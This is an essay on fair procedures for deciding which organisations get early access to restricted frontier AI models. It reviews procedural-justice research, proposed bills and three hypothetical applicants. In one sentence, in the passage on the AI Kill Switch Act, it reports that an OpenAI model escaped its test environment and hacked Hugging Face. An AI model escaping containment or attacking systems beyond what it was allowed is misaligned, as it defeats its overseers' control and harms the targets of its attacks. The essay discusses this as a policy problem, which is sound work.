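Models also go out of date quickly. Google restricted a Gemini 3.5 hacking model to governments and trusted partners in July 2026 and announced Gemini 4 Carbon in October. The courts in the Hesai and Iranian group cases ordered officials to reconsider but left the designations in force meanwhile. Ralls's wind farms were still worth contesting three years after the President's order, but a bank that gets a fresh decision after a year may have won access to a model it no longer wants. Reconsideration is more useful if officials approve organisations generally rather than model by model, because the bank's new status would then cover the next release.

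The developer's position between the government and the user is less new than it looks, since BIS also writes to exporters rather than to their customers, and Rhode Island's commission wrote to the book distributor rather than the publishers. With trusted partners, though, either the developer or the officials may be able to turn an organisation away, and neither has to say which of them did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each independently rejects 10% of suitable organisations by mistake. Together they reject

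1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 19%

Of every 19 organisations wrongly rejected, the developer alone would have rejected nine, officials alone would have rejected another nine, and both would have rejected one. An appeal against the government's decision could therefore let in only nine of the 19 by itself.

Finally, many of the people affected are foreign. A Canadian engineer can invoke the Due Process Clause while working in California, but usually not from Toronto. Xiaomi and Hesai show that Chinese companies can win against the Pentagon in American courts. But Xiaomi won under the Administrative Procedure Act, and Congress has exempted export decisions from most of that Act.

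Foreign governments may not know whether they qualify either. Axios reported in August that it was unclear whether any would count as trusted partners. The European Union declined to comment and Britain did not respond. Governments can at least raise the matter through their embassies, which a hospital in Toronto can't easily do.

### Whether fair procedure makes people accept a decision

Another possible reason for governments to follow fair procedures is that people may accept an unwelcome decision more readily if they think officials reached it fairly. Much of the research on this goes back to the psychologist Tom Tyler's 1990 book *Why People Obey the Law*.

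*Understanding Legal Compliance* (Hamilton, 1991), a review of Tyler's book, describes how he gathered his evidence. In the spring of 1984, Tyler interviewed a random sample of 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone for about 25 minutes each. A year later he interviewed 804 of them again. To study the effect of real encounters with the law, he used only people who had dealt with the police or courts and had a stake in the result: 652 in the first round and 291 in the second.

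Tyler interviewed the same people twice, so he could examine whether their views of the authorities changed after an encounter with them. He found that people obeyed the law mainly because they thought it was morally right or the authorities were legitimate, and less out of self-interest. Whether they saw the authorities as legitimate depended heavily on whether they thought the procedures were fair, which they judged largely by things other than the result, such as whether they had a chance to speak.

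Hamilton admired the study but warned that its causal models were theories and that other models might fit the same data. She thought the second interviews were its greatest strength, but that their results most needed replication because the samples were small. She also doubted that fair procedure could keep people loyal through severe hardship, and wrote that when citizens are "too short of potatoes", free speech about potatoes may not help.

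Someone who already respects the police may remember a traffic stop as polite, so it is hard to tell whether fair treatment leads to respect or respect leads people to see their treatment as fair. Political scientists had the same argument about unpopular Supreme Court rulings. Tyler and a colleague pointed to a correlation between thinking the Court fair and thinking it legitimate, and James Gibson questioned which caused which. *Institutional Legitimacy and Procedural Justice* concluded that neither side had conclusive evidence and turned to an experiment.

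Research on policing later drew similar criticism. *The Limits of Procedural Justice* notes that three decades of work had linked perceived fairness with perceived legitimacy, but finds little evidence that efforts to treat people more fairly would substantially improve cooperation. Trinkner (2019), in *Turning the corner on procedural justice theory*, describes how causation could run the other way, with people's sense of legitimacy, or their own obedience, shaping how fairly they think the police behave.

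Experiments can settle the direction of causation by assigning the procedure at random. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 500 articles on procedural fairness and found only 52 that varied the procedure experimentally. Only three of those measured whether people accepted the decision.

They then ran 27 experiments of their own in Sweden, mostly with high-school students. In some, participants read about a decision by voters, politicians or experts, such as banning religious symbols in schools. In others, the researchers gave school classes money, about $290 on average, and varied how each class decided whether to donate it to Doctors Without Borders or keep it for a party.

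Whether people got the outcome they preferred consistently affected their acceptance about twice as much as the procedure did. In 25 of the 27 experiments, people also rated the procedure as fairer when they liked the result. In a further experiment about a local ban on begging, with 1,001 Swedish adults, the procedure had no statistically significant effect on acceptance.

A better procedure can raise acceptance only slightly even when perceived fairness and acceptance are strongly linked. Suppose a better procedure raises perceived fairness by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a full-point rise in perceived fairness raises acceptance by 0.5. Then the procedure raises acceptance by only 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1. Earlier researchers had mostly measured the link between perceived fairness and acceptance, but officials can change only the procedure.

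The Swedish experiments concerned policies that affect many people, whereas refusing a hospital access to a model is a decision about one applicant, closer to refusing a building permit. Fair treatment may matter more in decisions of this kind. Posch's thesis, which uses a randomised trial of policing in Scotland and several online experiments, supports a causal role for fair treatment, though it studied encounters with the police, where courtesy is a large part of the experience. Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, take a middle position, expecting modest effects on obedience to the law and arguing that fair treatment is valuable in its own right.

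There is much less evidence about companies. Lind, Kulik and colleagues (1993), in *Individual and Corporate Dispute Resolution*, studied how people and companies in court-ordered arbitration decided whether to accept an award. They described fairness as a mental shortcut, in which litigants judge an award partly by the process that produced it. This is the closest research to the access cases, but a company that dislikes an arbitration award can reject it and go to trial. A company that is denied early access to a model mostly has no similar option.

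The findings about individuals probably apply only partly to companies. Contempt in a refusal may anger managers as it would anyone else. But managers answer to shareholders and take legal advice, so a polite hearing is unlikely to make them abandon a strong claim worth millions. Reasons may still persuade them by showing their lawyers when a claim is weak. Sandvine was given a one-sentence explanation and reformed, while ABC had published rules and stated reasons to go on and sued. Both choices make sense given what each company stood to gain, but two cases can't establish how companies usually behave.

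Anthropic disliked the June order but didn't reject the government's authority. It said in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It had commercial reasons to sound reasonable, and it might have objected just as strongly to an order that met that standard.

Acceptance is also a risky aim for officials, because a courteous letter that calms a hospital they have wrongly refused access may stop the hospital from pointing out the mistake.

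## A procedure for access tiers, tested on three applicants

Most reforms proposed since June would protect the developer whose model the government restricts, but few would do much for a hospital or bank that officials left off the list of early users.

### Who proposes what

Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, wants Congress to create a security agency that reviews frontier models for up to 30 days before release. The agency would put its findings in writing, and outside experts would validate its work. If a credible and urgent threat appeared, the agency would review the claim within 72 hours, could impose a temporary order, and would have to give the developer a written decision within 30 days. The government would carry the burden of proof, and an order would lapse if officials missed a deadline.

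Rasser also wants remedies to scale with the severity of the risk. A narrow bypass might call for a patch and monitoring, a moderate risk for narrower access and more logging, and a severe one for temporary restrictions. In June, officials imposed a worldwide licence requirement about a day after hearing about the Fable bypass.

In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, an essay for the Center for Data Innovation, Maldonado thinks the administration could fix much of this itself. Officials would give the developer written notice, a fixed period to repair the fault and a way to appeal, and would escalate only if the repair failed. Software companies already handle security flaws roughly this way. The Center for American Progress wants disclosure and court review to apply to any restriction on a model "regardless of the authority used", and suggests that Congress might be able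 to override such a restriction.

Only one of these proposals deals mainly with how officials choose users. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises President Trump's June order for letting the director of the National Security Agency both set the threshold for covered models and decide which models meet it. It proposes independent assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which don't depend on AI developers for money. It also proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria for trusted partners based on the work an organisation does.

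Anthropic asked in June for a transparent statutory process, and its own draft bill later leaked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes the draft as a variation on a bill already in the House, stronger in some ways and weaker in others, and thought it might be no better than passing nothing because it would have overridden so much state law. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argues that the company needs regulation to preserve an effective oligopoly. If so, hospitals would still benefit from published criteria, but there would be good reason not to let the leading developers write them.

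### The two bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Section 8 of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Roughly, that means a present or impending danger that the model will contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

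The Secretary could start with a provisional order, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. The order would lapse within 45 days. The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide. A final order would need written findings of fact and would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made new findings and renewed it.

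Anthropic would have had far more protection under this bill than it got in June, but a judge probably still wouldn't have reviewed its case. Apart from some constitutional claims, no judge could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. If Anthropic had asked for a hearing on 12 June, Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, could have taken until 12 July to decide, and he lifted the controls before then, on 30 June. The Secretary could also choose the officer who held the hearing.

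Another clause would make section 8 the only way for any official, including the President, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophe. Officials could avoid the clause by giving a different ground. Lutnick cited a regulation about foreign military intelligence, and a later Secretary could do the same. The clause would probably not affect the trusted-partner list either, because officials don't justify giving defenders a short head start by citing imminent catastrophe.

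The bill would also let the Secretary restrict a model for "particular persons or categories of persons", which amounts to creating an access tier by order. But only the developer, not the users it restricts, could ask for a hearing or apply to have the order lifted.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the *AI Kill Switch Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) after an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security issue an order after an incident such as a loss of control over a model or unintended damage of at least $100 million. The developer would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. No answer from the Secretary within five days would count as a refusal. The developer could also petition the federal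 appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

Lieu and Moran would require the developer to tell users, as far as practicable, about an order and how it might affect them. Legion LegalTech, which sued over the June order, would have welcomed that. But the Secretary could also order a developer to suspend a particular account, and the account's owner would have no right to petition. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* pointed out that the Trump administration would decide when to use the power.

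Neither bill has moved quickly. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). A month later, one of its sponsors was pushing for a committee session in September (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

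### The case for no such power

Some critics want officials to have no say over releases. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, which the free-market James Madison Institute published before Trump signed his order, Loesel (2026) warns that government checkpoints expand in scope. China began in 2022 by requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms. In 2023 it added security assessments for public chatbots, and regulators later withheld approval until a model's answers suited official ideology. Loesel fears that an American official could similarly start by asking about hacking safeguards and end by asking why a model disagrees with federal policy. Loesel would rather rely on the voluntary tests that developers already do with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department.

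This is a serious argument against a licensing law, and procedure only partly answers it, since China's checks also had rules. An American developer could challenge a political demand in an independent court, as Anthropic did against the Pentagon, but only if it was willing to fight the government.

The problem with Loesel's alternative is that testing was already voluntary in June, and officials restricted Fable anyway. The R Street Institute objects to that use of export law partly because officials acted without published criteria or notice. It fears that any future administration could use the same tool against a company it finds inconvenient. Unless Congress passes a law taking the power away, officials will keep choosing users, with or without rules. Someone who opposes the power can still support a procedure for using it.

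### Which models to restrict, and for how long

One reasonable procedure would assess the model before vetting users, because vetting achieves little if anyone can download an equally capable model. Maldonado would require officials to show, before they restrict an American closed model, that open or foreign models do not already have the same ability. Otherwise the restriction pushes users towards models that no American authority can patch or switch off.

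Officials could apply this test with the classified benchmark they already use. They would run it on the best open models and publish only whether any of them matches the restricted model, not the scores. If one did, the access tier would end. If none did, the tier would last 30 days, and officials would have to repeat the test to extend it. This borrows the short, fixed period that the Supreme Court required of film censors in *Freedman*.

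Officials might answer that an open model can match a closed one on a benchmark and still be much worse at real attacks, so they would need to test the models on realistic tasks. Every additional capable model also makes attacks a little easier, as officials might point out, but the benefit of restricting access shrinks with each open model that catches up, while the hospitals without access lose as much as before.

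### Public criteria and a secret annex

Officials would publish the criteria for users before the next launch and invite comments on them, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did for the Entity List in 2007. An applicant would qualify for early access if it:

- defends critical infrastructure, or software that many others depend on;
- names the staff who will use the model;
- protects remote access with a second login step, which officials test;
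- is free from the control of a hostile government, including through its owners and main funders.

A classified annex would list the signs that make officials suspicious, such as particular front companies or patterns of logins. Officials could use it to decide whom to investigate but not to add a fifth requirement. Once admitted, an organisation would keep its status for a year, and that status would cover every model released in that time. It would then reapply on the same terms as a newcomer, so that the first list didn't become permanent, as American broadcast licences nearly did.

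Publishing criteria will help some hostile applicants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 organisations apply and ten are fronts for hostile groups. Officials catch nine of the fronts if the criteria are secret and eight if they are published, because a front can prepare. Publication also leads 100 honest organisations to fix a fault that would have disqualified them. If early access is worth $200,000 to each, the benefit of publication is $20 million, and one more front gets in. Publication is therefore worthwhile only if that front would do less than $20 million of damage on average.

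A serious break-in could easily cost more than that. But a developer can monitor how customers use a model it hosts, and if this stops three out of four fronts before they do harm, the break-even figure rises to $80 million. The case for publishing the criteria therefore depends partly on monitoring, and it is much weaker when partners receive a copy of the model.

### From application to decision

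A single office would handle applications and be accountable for the decisions. To take part in the government's framework, developers would have to tell refused customers whether the developer or government officials had refused them. The time limits below are judgement calls based on what agencies have managed elsewhere.

| Step | Time allowed | Latest day | Older practice behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
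| Office confirms receipt and names a contact | 2 days | 2 | Named official in BIS's intent-to-deny letters |
| Office admits the applicant or proposes a refusal | 12 days | 14 | BIS's 14-day product classifications |
| Applicant replies to a summary of the evidence | 10 days | 24 | *Ralls* and the No Fly List |
| Office makes a final decision, with reasons | 5 days | 29 | *Meltex*, where the commission gave none |
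| Applicant asks for an independent review | 10 days | 39 | BIS licence appeals, which go to the head of BIS |
| Reviewer decides | 15 days | 54 | *Esquel*, where nobody independent checked the facts |
| Court reviews the decision | No fixed limit | None | *Xiaomi* |

The office could extend its deadline once, by 14 days, if it had to make checks abroad, and would have to tell the applicant why. BIS can pause its deadline for as long as such checks take.

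Before refusing an application, the office would tell the applicant which criterion they failed, what facts supported that conclusion, and what would change the decision. If some of the evidence was classified, the office would write an unclassified summary specific enough for the applicant to respond to.

Officials who miss a deadline should face some consequence, so an applicant that heard nothing by day 14 could treat the silence as a refusal and go straight to the reviewer, who would ask the office to justify the refusal. Automatic admission would be dangerous, since a hostile applicant could benefit whenever the office was busy. The Kill Switch Act also treats silence as a refusal, which can at least be appealed, whereas exporters with stalled applications have no decision to appeal.

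### Emergency orders

Officials sometimes have to act before the people affected can respond, because an attack may be over before a hearing could finish. They could suspend a user or restrict a whole model immediately. The developer would tell affected customers the same day. Within 72 hours, officials would send the developer and any suspended user a written statement of the grounds, with the sensitive parts removed. The order would lapse on day 14 unless the independent reviewer found that the evidence supported it, and officials could not reissue it on the same facts.

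Nobody can examine a frontier model thoroughly in 72 hours. Rasser answers that reviewers would only have to check a specific claim against earlier tests of the same model, and CAISI has already done more than 40 evaluations. That is plausible for a reported bypass like the one in June, but less so for a model the government hasn't seen before. The 14-day limit is partly for such cases.

The FRONTIER Act's limit is 45 days, two and a half times as long as the June order lasted. Under a 14-day limit, the order would have lapsed on 26 June unless Lutnick had convinced somebody outside his chain of command.

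A justified order could lapse because the reviewer was overloaded or the officials were disorganised. This matters less when the order covers a single customer, because the developer can still cut off the account under its own terms of service. When the order covers a whole model, the reviewer could allow one seven-day extension while reading the file.

### The reviewer and the courts

The reviewer would have a security clearance, a fixed term and no connection with the office that refused the applicant. Rasser also proposes fixed terms to protect a new agency from political pressure, along with conflict-of-interest rules and public funding instead of industry fees. The reviewer could read the classified file and question the officials who wrote it. A lawyer from a small pool with existing clearances could argue for the applicant.

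If the reviewer ordered the office to admit an applicant, the head of the agency could still overrule the decision, but only personally and in writing. Someone who answers to the President would therefore make the final decision on security. A determined administration could ignore the reviewer, but doing so would create a record for a court.

A refused applicant could then sue, and a judge would apply the arbitrary-and-capricious test. Judges can read classified evidence in private, as a federal judge must now do for the drone maker DJI, so a lawsuit need not disclose the secrets officials worry about. The applicant would already have received an unclassified summary of the evidence. A hostile applicant would still learn from the refusal that officials suspect it, but a front company that never gets access under the present system can infer the same thing.

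Trump could adopt most of this by executive order, as President Clinton did with the export timetable. Reliable court review would require a statute, as would funding that a later administration can't divert. Rasser expects that Congress will have to act anyway if judges apply the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of vast importance. Mark and Scher advise regulators who approve models to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. For a user, the obvious starting date is the day of the admission letter. After that, removing the user would take away something it already had, and the Constitution would probably require officials to explain why.

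### Contacts, totals and staff

The office would log every outside contact about an applicant or model, whether from a rival, a developer, a member of Congress or another part of the government. The applicant could see the entries that concerned it, except any that exposed an intelligence source. The reasons for the rule include the lobbying over Miami's Channel 10 and the call from Amazon's chief executive that, as Herrera and Nolan reported, set off the June order. Rasser remarks that outcomes now depend on "which chief executive has which secretary's cell phone number". A log wouldn't stop a useful warning, but it would let officials check whether the caller had something to gain.

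Every three months the office would publish how many organisations had applied, how many it had admitted and refused, how many were still waiting, how long decisions took, and how often the reviewer reversed them. BIS publishes no such totals for the companies that ask to come off the Entity List and fail. The office would also split the totals by size of organisation.

That split matters because large firms have an advantage in almost any process, and complicated rules like the AI Diffusion Rule add to it. A short form and a pass mark reduce the advantage, since a large bank gains nothing by exceeding the security standard. If the totals showed officials admitting 90% of large applicants and 30% of small ones with similar security, small applicants would have evidence for a complaint, which they can't gather today.

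The objection about staff is harder to answer. According to Rasser, CAISI has roughly 30 people and has received about $30 million in total since 2024. Under one proposed framework, developers may release a model if CAISI doesn't finish testing it in time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says this framework would bind developers only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity".

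Checking users is much less work than testing models, however. Suppose 2,000 organisations apply in a year, each application takes 12 hours, and 300 proposed refusals take another 20 hours each. That comes to 30,000 hours, or about 18 full-time staff. At $250,000 each, they would cost $4.5 million a year, around 5% of the $84 million that, according to Rasser, the Institute for Progress thinks a properly equipped CAISI needs. The estimate would be too low if applications flooded in, as they did for the FCC's free phone licences, but that is less likely here because nobody could resell trusted-partner status.

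Private assessors might eventually take over some of the checking. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government must do this work itself at first, because no independent market for it exists yet. The research centres that the Federation of American Scientists suggests for testing models already have secure facilities and could help check difficult applicants.

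### The rural hospital's security contractor

A 40-person firm in Nebraska handles computer security for eleven rural hospitals. It wants early access to the next restricted model to search the hospitals' software for flaws.

Under the procedure, the office confirms receipt on day 1 and proposes a refusal on day 9. The firm meets the first two criteria, but its technicians share one administrator account with no second login step. The office's letter tells the firm to give each technician a separate account and add a second login step to each. The firm does so and replies on day 15. The office tests the logins and, on day 20, admits the firm for a year.

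Twenty days is longer than the GPT-5.6 preview lasted, so a firm that applied on launch day would miss that model's head start but be ready for the next one. The repair would also make the hospitals safer, even if the firm never used the model.

Under present practice the firm can write to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency or to the developer, but it has no form or deadline to rely on. On day 20 the preview is over, the technicians are still sharing an account, and the firm may well have heard nothing. Google's Fairwind Program at least publishes its conditions, but it limits access to a partner's internal security team, which may not suit a firm whose clients are hospitals.

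### The US start-up with developers in Canada

A start-up in Oregon makes software that helps banks find flaws in their payment systems. It has 30 employees, six of them in Toronto, and has been a trusted partner since spring. On day 0, officials suspend its access because they have intelligence that a hostile service is using one of its accounts.

The developer tells the start-up about the government's suspension the same day. The start-up receives the statement of grounds on day 3. The ground is that one account, belonging to a developer outside the United States, connected twice in May from a network that officials associate with a foreign intelligence service. The statement gives the two dates but leaves out how officials know about the network.

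The start-up checks its records and finds that the engineer was on holiday on both dates, so somebody had probably stolen the password. It closes the account, sends the records on day 5, and asks officials to restore the rest of its access. They agree on day 8. The officials were right that something was wrong, and the start-up could find out what had happened only because they had told it the dates.

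Legion got no such letter in June, and it regained access to Fable without any finding about the company or its Canadian staff. According to Maldonado, Commerce restored access to Mythos 5 first for roughly 100 vetted American institutions. A company that wasn't among them had no way to ask why. If officials today asked a developer to drop the Oregon start-up, the start-up might hear only that the developer had closed its account.

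A rule based on nationality would also have missed the thief. The R Street Institute notes that ordinary software can disguise a user's location, and that an American could pass a model's answers to a foreigner. Officials would learn more by checking how an organisation controls its accounts than by checking its employees' nationalities.

### The foreign university laboratory

A computer-security laboratory at a university in Warsaw finds flaws in open-source software that hospitals use worldwide, including in the United States. American officials have classified evidence that one of the laboratory's funders is a front for a foreign army.

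The office writes on day 14 that it needs to make checks abroad. On day 28 it proposes a refusal under the fourth criterion. Its summary states that a company that funds much of the laboratory's equipment appears to answer to a foreign military. The summary doesn't name the company, but the laboratory has three corporate funders and can guess which one officials mean. The laboratory replies on day 36 that the grant ended last year, and encloses its accounts.

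Officials doubt that the connection has ended and refuse the application on day 41. The laboratory asks for a review on day 43. The reviewer reads the classified file and upholds the refusal on day 58. She tells the laboratory that the accounts are genuine, that other evidence outweighs them, and that it can reapply after it returns the equipment. The laboratory could still sue, but a university would probably not pay American lawyers to get access to a model that will soon be on general release.

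This is the least satisfying of the three results, because the laboratory may be innocent and can't see the evidence behind the decision. But someone independent has read the file, and the laboratory knows which funder to drop and what to do next. Rasser suggests that the United States and its allies recognise each other's security evaluations of models. If they did the same for users, Polish officials could check the funder and vouch for the laboratory.

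Under present practice, the laboratory probably has no answer on day 58 and doesn't know whether foreign organisations can qualify. It might reasonably give up and use a Chinese open model, which American officials can't monitor or switch off.
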